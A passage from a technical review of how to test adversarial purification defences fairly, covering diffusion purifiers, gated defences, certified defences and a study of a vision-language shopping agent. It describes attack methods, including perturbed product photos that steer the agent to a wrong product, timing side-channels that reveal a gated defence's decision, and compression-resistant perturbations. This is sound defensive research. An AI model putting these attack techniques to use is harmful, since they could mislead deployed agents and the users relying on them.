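The edge map also makes attacks harder, because edge detection uses hard thresholds that block the gradient. The attacker can still change the edges that guide the purifier, so a thorough test would replace the edge detector with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. Neither paper reports a long PGD attack with gradients through every part of the purifier, so the speed of OSCP and DBLP is much better established than their robustness.

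### Noise without denoising

Denoising takes almost all of a diffusion purifier's time, so leaving it out would save the most. In *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the full diffusion purifier AudioPure with a version that adds the noise but skips the denoising, using systems that check a speaker's identity by voice. They measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the system wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects speakers equally often. Across a range of noise levels, the two versions had nearly the same equal error rate on attacked recordings.

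The attack was 50 steps of MI-FGSM, a variant of PGD that carries momentum from one step to the next. Bai and colleagues applied both purifiers to recordings that MI-FGSM had already altered, which suggests that the attack targeted the verification system alone. If so, the result shows that noise is enough to disrupt an attack not designed to withstand it. But in the image tests in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, noise followed by smoothing stopped most attacks on the classifier alone, but hardly any that the attacker had prepared with a stand-in purifier.

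Bai and colleagues do not rely on plain noise for their own defence. They train a network to choose part of the noise for each recording:

noise = λ · d(x) + √(1 − λ²) · random noise

Here d(x) is a unit vector that the network predicts from the recording x, and λ sets its weight. During training, the network sees clean and attacked recordings and learns noise that helps a fixed verification system recognise the speaker in both. They report that the defence remains competitive with other purifiers under adaptive attacks that take it into account. This is better evidence for the trained version than the comparison with AudioPure is, but it does not apply to plain noise.

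Audio researchers often report speed as a real-time factor, which is the processing time divided by the length of the recording. The trained defence has a factor as low as 0.014, so ten seconds of speech can take as little as 0.14 seconds to process. Denoising becomes optional and is useful mainly when people will listen to the result.

### What a vote costs

Voting multiplies the compute time of purification by the number of draws. In the web-page tests of *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, one draw took 63.70 seconds with a 200-step loop and 1.41 seconds with four steps. Both took about a third of a second per step, so the number of steps explains nearly all the difference.

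| Number of votes | 200 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.7 s | 1.4 s |
| 5 | 5.3 min | 7.1 s |
| 20 | 21.2 min | 28.2 s |

Twenty votes with the four-step loop take less than half as long as one draw with the 200-step loop. A fair comparison would therefore give the four-step purifier up to 45 votes, which is how many fit into the 63.70 seconds that one 200-step draw takes.

These totals assume that the draws run one after another. A GPU with spare capacity can run several at once, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. A tester should report both, because a busy service has to pay for all the computation.

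### Purifying only suspicious inputs

A gated defence saves time by running its full purifier only on inputs that look attacked. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* describes one for software that distinguishes real from synthetic speech. It works in three stages:

1. Probe. Purify the recording lightly and compare the detector's scores before and after. Light purification usually shifts the score of an attacked recording much more than that of a clean one.

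2. Gate. If the shift is below a threshold, chosen on clean recordings, pass on the original recording unchanged.

3. Purify. If the shift is above the threshold, purify the recording strongly and give the result to the detector.

The expected time per input is

E[T] = T_probe + r · T_full

where r is the share of inputs that the gate flags. Attacked inputs took 45.46 seconds on average and benign ones 8.23 seconds. Subtracting one from the other removes the cost of the probe:

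(r_attacked − r_benign) · T_full = 37.23 s

The difference between the two flag rates cannot exceed 1, so full purification takes at least 37.23 seconds. If the gate made no mistakes, the probe would take 8.23 seconds and full purification exactly 37.23. Since the two averages already include the gate's mistakes, the average time for any mixture of inputs is

8.23 + 37.23 · a seconds

where a is the share of attacked inputs.

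| Share of attacked inputs | Average time |
|---|---|
| 0% | 8.2 s |
| 1% | 8.6 s |
| 10% | 12.0 s |
| 50% | 26.8 s |
| 100% | 45.5 s |

With a perfect gate, the defence is faster on average than purifying every input strongly if fewer than 78% of inputs are attacked. An average time is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also states what share of inputs were attacked.

An attacker can deliberately slow the system down, even if the detector classifies every recording correctly, because each flagged recording takes about 5.5 times as long to process as a benign one. If altered recordings made up a tenth of the traffic, the average processing time would rise by 45%. The operator can limit how many recordings each user may submit, but should still plan capacity for the slow case.

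The difference in time can also reveal the gate's decision. An attacker who gets an answer after 8 seconds instead of 45 can infer that the gate let the recording through, and use this to search for perturbations that avoid strong purification. Returning every answer after the same delay would hide the decision, but users would lose the faster answers. An adaptive test of a gated defence should therefore include one attacker who tries to keep the score shift below the threshold and another who can observe response times.

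### Why slow defences get weaker tests

An attack with 200 steps and 20 EOT samples requires 4,000 purifications per image. The table multiplies this number by the published times and does not count the backward passes that compute the gradients.

| Purifier | One purification | Attack on one image | Attack on 512 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Kim, eight rounds | 46.98 s | 52 hours | 3 years |
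| DiffPure | 4.13 s | 4.6 hours | 98 days |
| NADD | 1.08 s | 1.2 hours | 26 days |
| OSCP | 0.1 s | 7 minutes | 2.4 days |

(The OSCP time comes from a different GPU. Batching and additional GPUs would shorten all of these times.)

When a purifier is slow, testers weaken the attack or use fewer images. Nguyen and colleagues planned 200 PGD steps for CIFAR-10 but only 20 for ImageNet, and *AMRM-Pure* gives the computation needed for attacks as its reason for testing 512 images. If two purifiers get the same amount of GPU time for testing, the slower one will face the weaker attack and may rank higher for that reason alone.

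The number of attack steps and EOT samples should therefore be the same for all defences. If the full attack needs too much compute, the tester can run it on a small random subset and check how much further it lowers accuracy than a lighter attack. A surrogate that needs less compute can also help, as it did when Lee and Kim attacked DiffPure through a shorter version of it.

Running time does not justify a weak attack on a fast purifier. Lei and colleagues completed their evaluation of OSCP in 3 hours, compared with 48 hours for GDMP, but their adaptive attack used only ten steps and no EOT. By the estimate above, the forward passes for 200 steps with 20 samples would take less than three days on one GPU.

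## What makes a comparison with other defences fair?

Developers of a new purifier have to compare it with existing ones, and the easiest way is to copy robust accuracies from earlier papers. The published figures for DiffPure show why this is unreliable. The figures below are for CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. WRN-28-10 and WRN-70-16 are both WideResNets, the usual type of classifier in these tests, and WRN-70-16 is the larger.

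| Robust accuracy | Measured by | Gradient | Scoring rule | Classifier | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70.64 | Nie and colleagues | Adjoint | One purification | WRN-28-10 | 512 |
| 51.13 | Lee and Kim | Surrogate | One purification | WRN-70-16 | 512 |
| 48.05 | Kassis and colleagues | Full | One purification | WideResNet | 256 |
| 46.84 | Lee and Kim | Surrogate | One purification | WRN-28-10 | 512 |
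| 42.75 | Du and colleagues | Full | Average of 50 | WRN-28-10 | 510 |
| 39.45 | Kassis and colleagues | Full | Majority of ten | WRN-70-16 | 256 |
| 17.19 | Kassis and colleagues | Full | All ten correct, at every attack step | WRN-70-16 | 256 |

A new purifier with 50% robust accuracy would beat DiffPure by 33 points or lose to it by 21, depending on which row is used for comparison. Lee and Kim's two results differ only in the classifier, and the larger classifier adds about four points. The attacks also range from 10 steps for the 48.05% result to 200 for Lee and Kim's. Each number depends on the classifier, attack and scoring rule as well as the purifier, so it can serve as a baseline only for a test that uses the same three.

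### Copied figures in recent papers

Hoang and colleagues report that their deterministic purifier, PurSAMERE, keeps an average accuracy of 66.2% over ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. Their table also lists 53.5% for ADBM and 49.1% for DiffPure, both copied from Li and colleagues. These results use the same perturbation budgets but different attacks. Hoang and colleagues tested PurSAMERE only with BPDA, and they label the copied figures as BPDA results too, with 200 steps and 20 EOT samples. But Li and colleagues describe their attack as PGD with gradients through the whole purifier, which is much stronger than BPDA against DiffPure.

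The order changes under BPDA. PurSAMERE scores 67.9%, lower than the 81.4% that Li and colleagues list for DiffPure under an ℓ∞ BPDA attack and the 70.5% that Wesego and Rooshenas list for ADBM. This comparison isn't fair either, because the attacker knew PurSAMERE's fixed random numbers but could not know the noise that the other two purifiers would draw. The results support the claim that PurSAMERE withstands BPDA about equally well in three norms, but not that it is more robust than ADBM or DiffPure.

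Copying figures from other papers also introduces errors. Hoang and colleagues give ADBM's ℓ1 accuracy as 53.5%, but that is its average over the three norms, and the correct figure is 49.6%. A reader could catch this without opening the other paper, because the three accuracies in the table (47.7%, 53.5% and 63.3%) average 54.8%, while the table gives their average as 53.5%.

*AMRM-Pure* lists 22.07% for a 2023 purifier by Zhang and colleagues. In the table by Li and colleagues, that figure belongs to the guided purifier GDMP, and a 2023 purifier by Zhang and colleagues has 43.75%. If both entries refer to the same purifier, the error makes it look 22 points weaker than it is. The same table in *AMRM-Pure* compares the paper's own results with WRN-28-10 to copied results with the larger WRN-70-16. This probably puts the new purifiers at a disadvantage, since a larger classifier tends to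 help.

### Purifiers against adversarially trained classifiers

Two of the most recent purifiers, NADD and RAMRM-Pure, appear to outperform adversarial training. The table shows their results with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, taken from Nguyen and colleagues for NADD and from *AMRM-Pure* for RAMRM-Pure. The last column shows the result for the best adversarially trained classifier of the same size in the same paper.

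| Purifier | Dataset and classifier | Purifier under AutoAttack | Purifier under PGD with EOT | Adversarial training under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NADD | CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 71.1 | 59.5 | 63.4 |
| NADD | CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | 71.0 | 60.0 | 66.6 |
| RAMRM-Pure | CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 75.8 | 62.1 | 63.4 |
| RAMRM-Pure | CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 40.1 | 29.9 | 35.7 |
| RAMRM-Pure | SVHN, WRN-28-10 | 66.1 | 55.9 | 61.9 |

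(CIFAR-100 has the same kind of images as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes.)

In every row, the purifier leads when both defences face AutoAttack but trails when it faces PGD with EOT instead. Using AutoAttack on both favours the purifier, because AutoAttack is the weaker of the two attacks against a random purifier and the stronger against a deterministic classifier. For example, NADD's best small rival kept 66.0% accuracy under PGD and 63.4% under AutoAttack. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, so it is fairer to compare the lowest accuracy measured for each defence under any attack. Li and colleagues followed this principle by using PGD with EOT against purifiers and AutoAttack against adversarially trained classifiers.

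*AMRM-Pure* justifies using AutoAttack for both sides as a matter of fairness. With the lower figures, RAMRM-Pure's 12-point lead on CIFAR-10 becomes a 1.2-point deficit. Both this deficit and NADD's 3.9-point deficit with the smaller classifier are within the margin of error of a test on 512 images. The evidence suggests that both purifiers are roughly as robust as adversarial training in those two rows and less robust in the other three.

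The choice of rival defence matters as much as the choice of attack. Li and colleagues list a WRN-70-16 from 2023 that kept 70.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, but Nguyen and colleagues do not include it. Against this classifier, NADD's lead under AutoAttack falls from 4.4 points to 0.3, and its deficit under the stronger attack grows from 6.6 points to 10.7. NADD's ImageNet record of 44.2%, also measured under AutoAttack, comes from a comparison with only four adversarially trained models, the best of which has 39.1%. Showing that a purification defence beats adversarial training in general would require testing it with a PGD attack with EOT and comparing it with the strongest current adversarially trained model.

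TARO's lead over adversarial training is larger. In their ℓ∞ comparison on CIFAR-10, Wesego and Rooshenas report 88.3% for TARO and 66.0% for the best adversarially trained classifier. TARO gets 71.1% in the stricter AutoAttack test, with gradients through the whole purifier, and the classifier's AutoAttack figure is 63.4%. This reduces the lead from 22 points to under 8, with a margin of error of about 8 because the stricter test used 128 images. PGD with EOT lowered the scores of the purifiers in the table above by another 10 to 14 points. A similar drop would put TARO behind the classifier but leave the related method AAOpt, which kept 85.5% in the stricter test, well ahead. The drop may not be similar, so TARO and AAOpt still need to be tested against PGD with EOT.

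Li and colleagues make a different case for purification. They argue that ADBM beats adversarial training under black-box attacks, even in the norm that the classifiers trained on. On SVHN, they ran three attacks that query the system and one that transfers images from the undefended classifier:

| Attack | Best adversarially trained classifier | DiffPure | ADBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 75.2 | 93.0 | 93.2 |
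| Square | 67.2 | 92.2 | 93.3 |
| SPSA | 80.4 | 92.2 | 93.5 |
| Transfer | 88.6 | 91.5 | 92.9 |

RayS and Square search for a damaging change by trial and error, and each had 5,000 search steps. SPSA estimates a gradient from the outputs for randomly altered copies of the image.

Under the Square attack, ADBM's accuracy hardly differs from its clean accuracy of 93.5%. For white-box attacks on the same dataset, *AMRM-Pure* lists 47.9% for ADBM and 61.9% for a classifier from the same adversarial training method. The Square result is therefore within about five points of the white-box result for the classifier, but 45 points above it for ADBM. A random purifier makes it hard for an attack that learns from the outputs to distinguish the effect of a small change from the effect of fresh noise. The black-box results are relevant to a company whose attackers know nothing about the defence and can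 send only a few thousand queries, but they don't show that ADBM is the more robust defence.

### RobustBench as a yardstick

Researchers often take their adversarially trained rivals from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers. It uses standardised attacks, which are reliable only for some kinds of model. Croce and colleagues name three kinds that RobustBench excludes:

- Models with zero gradients. Most of the attacks in AutoAttack need a gradient to follow. JPEG compression belongs here, because it rounds numbers and its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

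- Random models. These include DiffPure and most other diffusion purifiers, for which AutoAttack is a weak test.

- Models that run an optimisation on each input. The optimisation can stop a standard attack from working properly, and approximations such as BPDA get worse over many iterations. PurSAMERE is deterministic but belongs here.

Croce and colleagues concede that these exclusions may hold back the development of robust models. An adversarially trained classifier normally meets all three requirements, so its AutoAttack score is a fairly reliable estimate. A purifier with a higher AutoAttack score does not rank first on RobustBench, because that score is unreliable under the benchmark's rules.

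The ranking is still useful for choosing which classifiers to compare with a purifier. A tester can take the leading classifier for the same dataset, norm and budget, and a second one the same size as the purifier's own classifier. The comparison should state the date, because the leader changes. The classifier with 70.7% dates from 2023, so anyone making a comparison now should look for a stronger one.

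### Which defences belong in the comparison

A purifier's results are hard to interpret unless the same table contains four other kinds of system:

- The undefended classifier, as the baseline for both clean and robust accuracy.

- Cheap transformations, such as JPEG compression, blurring, or noise without denoising. They show what the generative model adds. The main comparisons in *ADBM*, *NADD*, *AMRM-Pure*, *PurSAMERE* and *TARO* include none of these three. Räber and colleagues' strongest attack left JPEG with 5.2% accuracy on ImageNet, so good purifiers would probably win easily, but the margin matters to someone who has to pay for the computation.

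- The strongest earlier purifiers, which the tester runs again with the same classifier, images, attack and scoring rule. Wesego and Rooshenas did this for AAOpt. They gave it the same classifier, diffusion model and attack settings as TARO, with 20 random samples for both the attack and the defence.

- Adversarially trained classifiers. If the developers claim only ℓ∞ robustness, a classifier trained on ℓ∞ attacks is the right rival. If they claim robustness across norms, they should also include a classifier trained on several norms at once. All the adversarially trained classifiers in the table by Li and colleagues trained on ℓ∞ attacks alone, so their low ℓ1 and ℓ2 scores show what happens without such training, not the best that adversarial training can do.

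### Training data, access to the classifier and tuning

*AMRM-Pure* points out that its adversarially trained rivals used a million additional training images, while its own purifiers used no extra data. This difference doesn't necessarily put the purifiers at a disadvantage, because both approaches can rely on a generative model. Adversarial training with a diffusion model generates extra training images, and the 2023 classifier with 70.7% used about 50 million of them. A diffusion purifier instead runs its generative model on every input at test time. A fair table would state, for each defence, how many real images each component was trained on, how many generated images the developers added, and whether they trained on attacks.

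Part of a defence's lead can also come from access to the classifier. ADBM needs the classifier's gradients during training, whereas DiffPure needs no access. ADBM's average accuracy over three norms was 53.5%, compared with 49.1% for DiffPure, but it fell to 50.1% when Li and colleagues generated the perturbations without the classifier. A developer without access to the classifier's gradients would therefore lose most of ADBM's gain over DiffPure.

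PurSAMERE's developers trained its classifier on purified images. They could find out how much of the result comes from the purifier by putting it in front of an ordinary classifier, or by training a classifier on DiffPure's outputs and comparing the two systems.

Testers can also disagree about which settings treat two defences equally. Li and colleagues ran DiffPure and ADBM with the same deterministic sampler and five denoising steps, and ADBM led by 47.7% to 42.2%. When they ran DiffPure with 100 steps and a random sampler like its original one, it scored 45.8%. That is 1.9 points below ADBM's five-step result, a gap about as large as the variation between runs. Both comparisons are legitimate, and the relevant one depends on how many steps a user can run. ADBM is clearly better at five steps, but it may be no more robust than DiffPure for a user who can run 100.

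Uneven tuning sometimes shows in the clean accuracy. An attack cannot affect accuracy on unattacked images, so a defence with fixed settings should have the same clean accuracy whichever norm the attacker uses. With WRN-28-10, Nguyen and colleagues report a clean accuracy for NADD of 90.2% in their ℓ∞ results and 93.3% in their ℓ2 results, and they found that the best settings differ between the norms. Lee and Kim's purifier, the closest rival, has 90.2% in both. NADD was therefore tuned separately for each norm, while Lee and Kim's purifier apparently was not.

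Low clean accuracy can also be a sign of a badly tuned baseline. *AMRM-Pure* lists 45.2% clean accuracy for DiffPure on CIFAR-100. An undefended classifier of the same design reaches 81.6% in tests by Wesego and Rooshenas, and a version of DiffPure with further training reaches 66.0% in *AMRM-Pure*. Purification may destroy fine distinctions between 100 classes more easily than distinctions between ten. But DiffPure loses only about five points on CIFAR-10, so a loss of 36 points on CIFAR-100 is a reason to check the settings before using its 11.6% robust accuracy as a baseline.

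The simplest remedy is to tune each defence the same amount. The tester decides in advance how many settings to try for each one, tries them on the same separate set of images, and matches the defences on clean accuracy before comparing their robustness.

### Certified defences

For diffusion purifiers, a certificate of robustness usually relies on randomised smoothing. The system adds Gaussian noise to the input many times, denoises and classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. If each copy gets that label with a probability of at least p, where p is above one half, then no change shorter than

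R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

in the ℓ2 norm can make a different label more probable. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The system has to estimate p from a finite number of copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability, not with certainty.

With σ = 0.25, a certificate for the common ℓ2 budget of 0.5 requires p to be at least 97.7%. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is much harder to cover because it allows changes of ℓ2 length up to 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image. Even if 10,000 noisy copies all got the same label, R would be only about 0.80 at 99.9% confidence.

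Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas accuracy under attack is an upper bound. If a certified defence has 40% certified accuracy and a purifier keeps 60% under attack, the certified defence could still be more robust. A tester who wants to rank them should attack both with the same budget and scoring rule, and report the certificate as additional information. The guarantee also applies only to the whole voting system, so someone who deploys the same purifier with one purification per input does not get it.

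Because certification needs so many samples per input, the comparison should also report running time, which a user can then weigh against the guarantee.

### How to check a re-implementation

A tester who runs someone else's purifier can easily weaken it by mistake, for example with a wrong noise level or a different scaling of the pixel values. The following order of checks makes such mistakes easier to find:

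1. Measure the classifier's accuracy without the purifier and compare it with the published figure.

2. Measure clean accuracy with the purifier, using the published settings and readout.

3. Repeat the published attack, even if it is known to be weak, and score it in the published way.

4. Check the gradient, then strengthen the attack, changing one thing at a time.

Du and colleagues' copy of DiffPure had 89.00% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with one purification, close to the 89.02% that Nie and colleagues reported. They also repeated the original BPDA attack on an energy-based purifier and measured 53.5% accuracy, close to the published 54.9%. These matches make it unlikely that a much lower accuracy under a stronger attack is due to a broken copy of the defence.

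A mismatch can reveal a problem with the images instead. On ImageNet, Du and colleagues measured 82% clean accuracy for DiffPure with one of their two classifiers, whereas Nie and colleagues had reported 71.2%. This difference is larger than chance would normally produce on 100 images. The undefended classifiers got 90% of these images right, so the sample was probably easier than average. Easier images should make a defence look more robust, yet accuracy under attack was 33%, lower than the published 44.4%. The attack may therefore be stronger than the 11-point difference suggests.

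The attack needs the same check as the defence. When Du and colleagues re-ran DiffAttack against DiffPure, it was less successful than the original, and they attribute the difference to scoring. They could test this by scoring their own run by the original rule. A result near the published 46.9% would show that their copy of the attack is as strong as the original.

### How the protocol can reverse a ranking

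Even when a tester runs both purifiers with equal care, the winner can depend on the protocol. Suppose that purifiers P and Q each face the same attack on 100 images. P is always right on 52 of the attacked images and always wrong on the other 48. Q is right 60% of the time on every image. The expected results are:

| Scoring rule | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| One purification | 52% | 60% |
| Majority of eleven purifications | 52% | 75% |
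| All ten purifications correct | 52% | 0.6% |

With one purification per image, Q's accuracy is 60%. An attacker who gets ten tries at an image fails against Q with probability 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, but gains nothing from retrying against P. Q is better for a system that answers once, and much better for one that can purify each image several times and take a vote. P is better if attackers can retry. The ranking depends on how repeated runs are scored, so a tester should choose the scoring rule that matches the deployment before seeing the results.

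When a ranking reverses because the attack changed, the choice between the two rankings doesn't depend on how the purifier is deployed. In the tests by Wesego and Rooshenas, TARO beat AAOpt by 88.3% to 85.1% when the attacker used gradients through one step of the inner loop. With gradients through the entire loop, AAOpt won by 85.5% to 71.1%, and this 14-point gap exceeds its margin of error of about 10 points. TARO's 88.3% is a looser upper bound on its ℓ∞ robustness than 71.1%, so the second ranking should replace the first until someone finds a stronger attack on either purifier.

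### Showing accuracy and time together

Robust accuracy, clean accuracy and running time trade off against each other, and any single score that combines them contains a hidden judgement about how much each one matters. A tester can avoid making that judgement by listing every defence that no other defence dominates. One defence dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one, so nobody has a reason to choose the dominated defence, whatever their priorities.

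*AMRM-Pure* gives all three measures for four versions of its purifier on CIFAR-10. The basic versions were not trained on attacks, and each comes with a smaller and a larger generative model. The table also includes the undefended WRN-70-16 and the adversarially trained one from 2023, with accuracies from Li and colleagues. The attack budgets are 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 1 for ℓ2. The purifiers were attacked with PGD with EOT, and the adversarially trained classifier with AutoAttack.

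| Defence | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMRM-Pure, smaller model | 88.6 | 40.5 | 53.5 | 18.3 s |
| AMRM-Pure, larger model | 92.0 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 32.9 s |
| RAMRM-Pure, smaller model | 90.1 | 45.2 | 60.7 | 11.8 s |
| RAMRM-Pure, larger model | 93.1 | 62.1 | 73.6 | 29.7 s |
| Undefended classifier | 97.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | One classifier pass |
| Adversarially trained classifier | 93.3 | 70.7 | 29.0 | One classifier pass |

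Among the purifiers, each basic version drops out because the RAMRM-Pure version with the same model size is faster and more accurate on every measure. Both RAMRM-Pure versions stay, since one is faster and the other more accurate.

If the comparison includes the classifiers and only ℓ∞ attacks matter, the adversarially trained classifier dominates all four purifiers, because it is at least as accurate on clean and attacked images and needs no purification. Only the two classifiers remain undominated, the undefended one because of its clean accuracy. If ℓ2 attacks also matter, the two RAMRM-Pure versions are no longer dominated, because they keep 60.7% and 73.6% accuracy under these attacks, while the adversarially trained classifier keeps 29.0%. The case for these purifiers therefore depends on attacks in a norm that the classifier was not trained on.

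The list also depends on the quality of the attack. The larger RAMRM-Pure version would have stayed on the list even without the ℓ2 results, because its AutoAttack figure in the ℓ∞ column is 75.8%.

DiffPure is missing from the table because its published time and accuracy may come from different settings. *AMRM-Pure* gives a time of 12.4 seconds for it but copies its accuracy from Li and colleagues, who used five denoising steps and a larger classifier. Combining figures from different settings can produce an entry for a system that nobody has ever run.

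A tester should rule out a defence only if another is clearly better on at least one measure and not clearly worse on any, so small differences should not count. For example, the adversarially trained classifier's clean accuracy is only 0.1 points higher than that of the larger RAMRM-Pure version, which is a tie for practical purposes, and the two systems use classifiers of different sizes. A tester can plot clean accuracy against robust accuracy with error bars, and label each point with its running time.

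## Do results on image classifiers carry over to AI agents and language models?

An image classifier assigns one label to one small picture, but an AI agent reads whole pages or documents and acts on them. A single altered product photo or planted sentence can therefore change what the agent does. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (November 2026) reports the most detailed test of diffusion purifiers for agents. The evidence for text is more scattered and mostly concerns defences that aren't purifiers.

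### An agent that reads shop pages and photographs

The agent in the study runs on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model, which takes pictures and text as input. It has two tasks. In the first, it receives a 960 × 540 pixel shop page showing a product name and five product cards, and has to choose the card that matches the name. In the second, called TextVQA, it answers a question about a photograph that contains writing.

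On shop pages, the attacker alters the photo of one wrong product so that the agent chooses it. The ℓ∞ budget is 64/255, which leaves visible marks. A real attacker needs such strong changes because websites shrink and compress the pictures that sellers upload. Two annotators recognised the altered products at least as well as clean ones, so the right answer stayed clear. On TextVQA, the attacker may change the whole photograph by up to 8/255.

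The grey-box attacker has a copy of the agent's model, which is realistic when agents use open models. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (2026), the source of the shop task, reports that an attack prepared on an open model also works well on fine-tuned versions of it.

The study compares three published purifiers that adapt their noise to the input. Divide-and-Conquer (DC) adds more noise where the model's attention concentrates. SSNI estimates a noise level for each image. DiffCAP, from *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (2025), adds noise until a model's internal representation of the image stabilises, then denoises it. For each task, the testers fixed every defence's readout on unattacked inputs before comparing robustness.

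### What purification does to small writing

DC normally shrinks its input to 256 × 256 pixels, the size its diffusion model takes. The testers instead cut the full-size picture into overlapping tiles of that size, purified each tile and blended the results. The table shows the loss in clean accuracy on TextVQA, in percentage points. DC-4 is DC with four denoising steps.

| Purifier | Readout | First set | Held-out set |
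|---|---|---|---|
| DC-4, input shrunk | Vote of 8 | 35.7 | 41.5 |
| DC-4, full size | Mean score of 4 draws | 10.8 | not tested |
| DC-4, full size | Vote of 20 | 4.0 | 5.9 |
| SSNI, full size | Vote of 10 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| DiffCAP, full size | Vote of 8 | −0.8 | −0.1 |

Shrinking a photograph destroys small letters, and no denoiser can reliably bring them back. The figures of 35.7 and 4.0 points also come from different readouts. The mean score of four separately graded draws measures how well the agent does without a vote. Even compared with that weaker readout, shrinking lowers the score by 25 points more, so most of the loss comes from the resolution.

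On a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, shrinking images for purification lowered performance by 58.8 points, 32.3 more than purifying them at full size. Purifying at full size must therefore have lowered performance by about 26 points, far more than on the first model, though it was better than shrinking on both.

The damage matters most in a few places. When the testers blanked the photo of the requested product, the agent's accuracy fell to 21%, about what it would get by guessing among five cards. Purifying only the product photos lowered accuracy on clean inputs about as much as purifying the whole page. On TextVQA, an attack confined to the letters succeeded on 25 of 50 images, while an attack on an equal area elsewhere succeeded on one of 21. An average image-quality score over the whole page would not show most of this, so the tester should measure accuracy on tasks that depend on the small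 details.

### Grey-box results on shop pages

The strongest test used perturbations that the attacker had optimised to survive random compression, rescaling, noise and blur. On 60 pages, DC-4 kept 85.0% accuracy. The testers compared it with JPEG compression, added noise and a reduction in the number of colour levels, all set to lose as much accuracy on clean inputs as DC-4. The best of these kept 40.0%. Without any defence, the agent chose the attacker's product on 37 of the 60 pages, so its accuracy was at most 38.3%, and these simple transformations may have helped very little. Much heavier JPEG compression kept 68.3%, but lost 7.5 points of accuracy on clean inputs instead of 3.0.

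This result is well supported. On 273 held-out pages with different kinds of products, DC-4 kept 83.2% against the worst of eight prepared perturbations, while the matched transformations kept at most 44.0%. On the second model, the figures for the compression-resistant attack were 78.3% and 28.3%.

The adaptive parts of the purifiers did not measurably improve robust accuracy on these pages. Removing DC-4's attention mask lowered robust accuracy on the held-out pages by 1.6 points (95% interval −0.7 to 4.0). SSNI scored 17.9 points lower on the held-out pages than a fixed noise level with the same clean accuracy, and it also scored lower on the first set. Its estimator hardly reacted to smooth, low-frequency perturbations. It raised the average noise level for the altered photo by only about 1%, presumably because a smooth stain looks like ordinary picture content.

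DiffCAP kept 30.0% and lowered the clean score by 1.0 point. A fixed noise level that lowered the clean score by the same amount kept 51.7%, so DiffCAP's stopping rule seems to have triggered too early.

Estimating the noise level does less harm when the perturbation is small. On TextVQA with a budget of 8/255, SSNI kept 84.7% accuracy and DC-4 kept 87.6%, compared with 22.8% for the undefended agent. The evidence against input-dependent noise therefore comes from the strong, visible attacks.

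### When the attacker knows the purifier

The adaptive attacker optimised a new perturbation for each page, using gradients through every denoising step. Each purifier's score is its lowest accuracy against the two versions of this attack and the grey-box perturbation.

| Defence | Clean cost | Pages | Grey-box accuracy | Adaptive accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC-4 | 3.0 | 60 | 87.5 | 57.5 |
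| DC-4 with more noise outside the mask | 5.3 | 60 | 89.2 | 80.8 |
| Fixed noise level of 0.2 | 4.0 | 60 | 85.0 | 50.8 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 60 | 40.0 | 8.3 |
| Added noise, no denoising | 3.4 | 60 | 39.6 | 12.1 |
| SSNI | 2.5 | 20 | 45.0 | 30.0 |
| DiffCAP | 1.0 | 20 | 25.0 | 10.0 |

(DC-4's grey-box accuracy is 87.5% here because the column uses all eight prepared perturbations. A worst case over more attacks should not exceed the earlier 85.0%, so fresh noise at scoring probably explains the difference.)

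DC-4 lost 30 points but still did far better than JPEG, which reduced clean performance by the same amount. Adding more noise gained less than two points against the grey-box attacker but 23 against the adaptive one. The added noise also reduced clean performance further, so a developer who ran only the grey-box test would have had little reason to use it.

The accuracy figures for the diffusion purifiers are upper bounds, and probably loose ones. The attack ran for 60 steps with two random draws per step, while Kassis and colleagues needed about 64 draws for a stable gradient on CIFAR-10. On 20 pages, the testers extended the attack to 180 steps and added a restart. Accuracy fell from 95.0% to 80.0% for the fixed noise level and from 97.5% to 95.0% for DC-4. These starting values are much higher than the 50.8% and 57.5% in the table, so the check does not show that the attack used for the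 table had converged.

Another check doubled the budget to 128/255 on ten pages, where DC-4 still kept 30% accuracy. Accuracy need not reach zero here, because the attacker controls only one of the five product photos. Even if the photo on the wrong card perfectly showed the requested product, the agent would have two matching cards to choose from. For a classifier, the same result would suggest a faulty attack.

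The samples are also small. The 95% interval for DC-4's adaptive accuracy runs from 45.0% to 70.0%, and SSNI's, measured on 20 pages, runs from 10.0% to 50.0%. The lead over JPEG is too large to be due to chance, but the ranking of the diffusion purifiers is much less certain.

### Why JPEG looked robust at some quality settings

JPEG divides an image into 8 × 8 pixel blocks and describes each block by 64 coefficients, one for each pattern of light and dark. It then rounds every coefficient to a multiple of a step size, which is larger at lower quality settings.

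Suppose a coefficient is 35 and the attacker raises it to 43. With a step size of 16, JPEG rounds 35 to 32 and 43 to 48, so the change survives. With a step size of 40, both become 40, and the change disappears. In general, for a step size Q and a clean coefficient that lies a distance r from its rounded value, JPEG erases any change smaller than

Q/2 − |r|

An attacker who has prepared for small steps may therefore make changes that larger steps erase. The testers demonstrated this on 126 TextVQA images with a budget of 8/255. They first used a set of attacks that included one prepared to resist JPEG compression at qualities from 60 to 95, then added another prepared for qualities from 10 to 95.

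| JPEG quality of the defence | Accuracy, attacker prepared for 60 to 95 | Accuracy with the wider attack added |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 66.9 | 57.1 |
| 30 | 60.1 | 51.9 |
| 50 | 47.9 | 47.1 |

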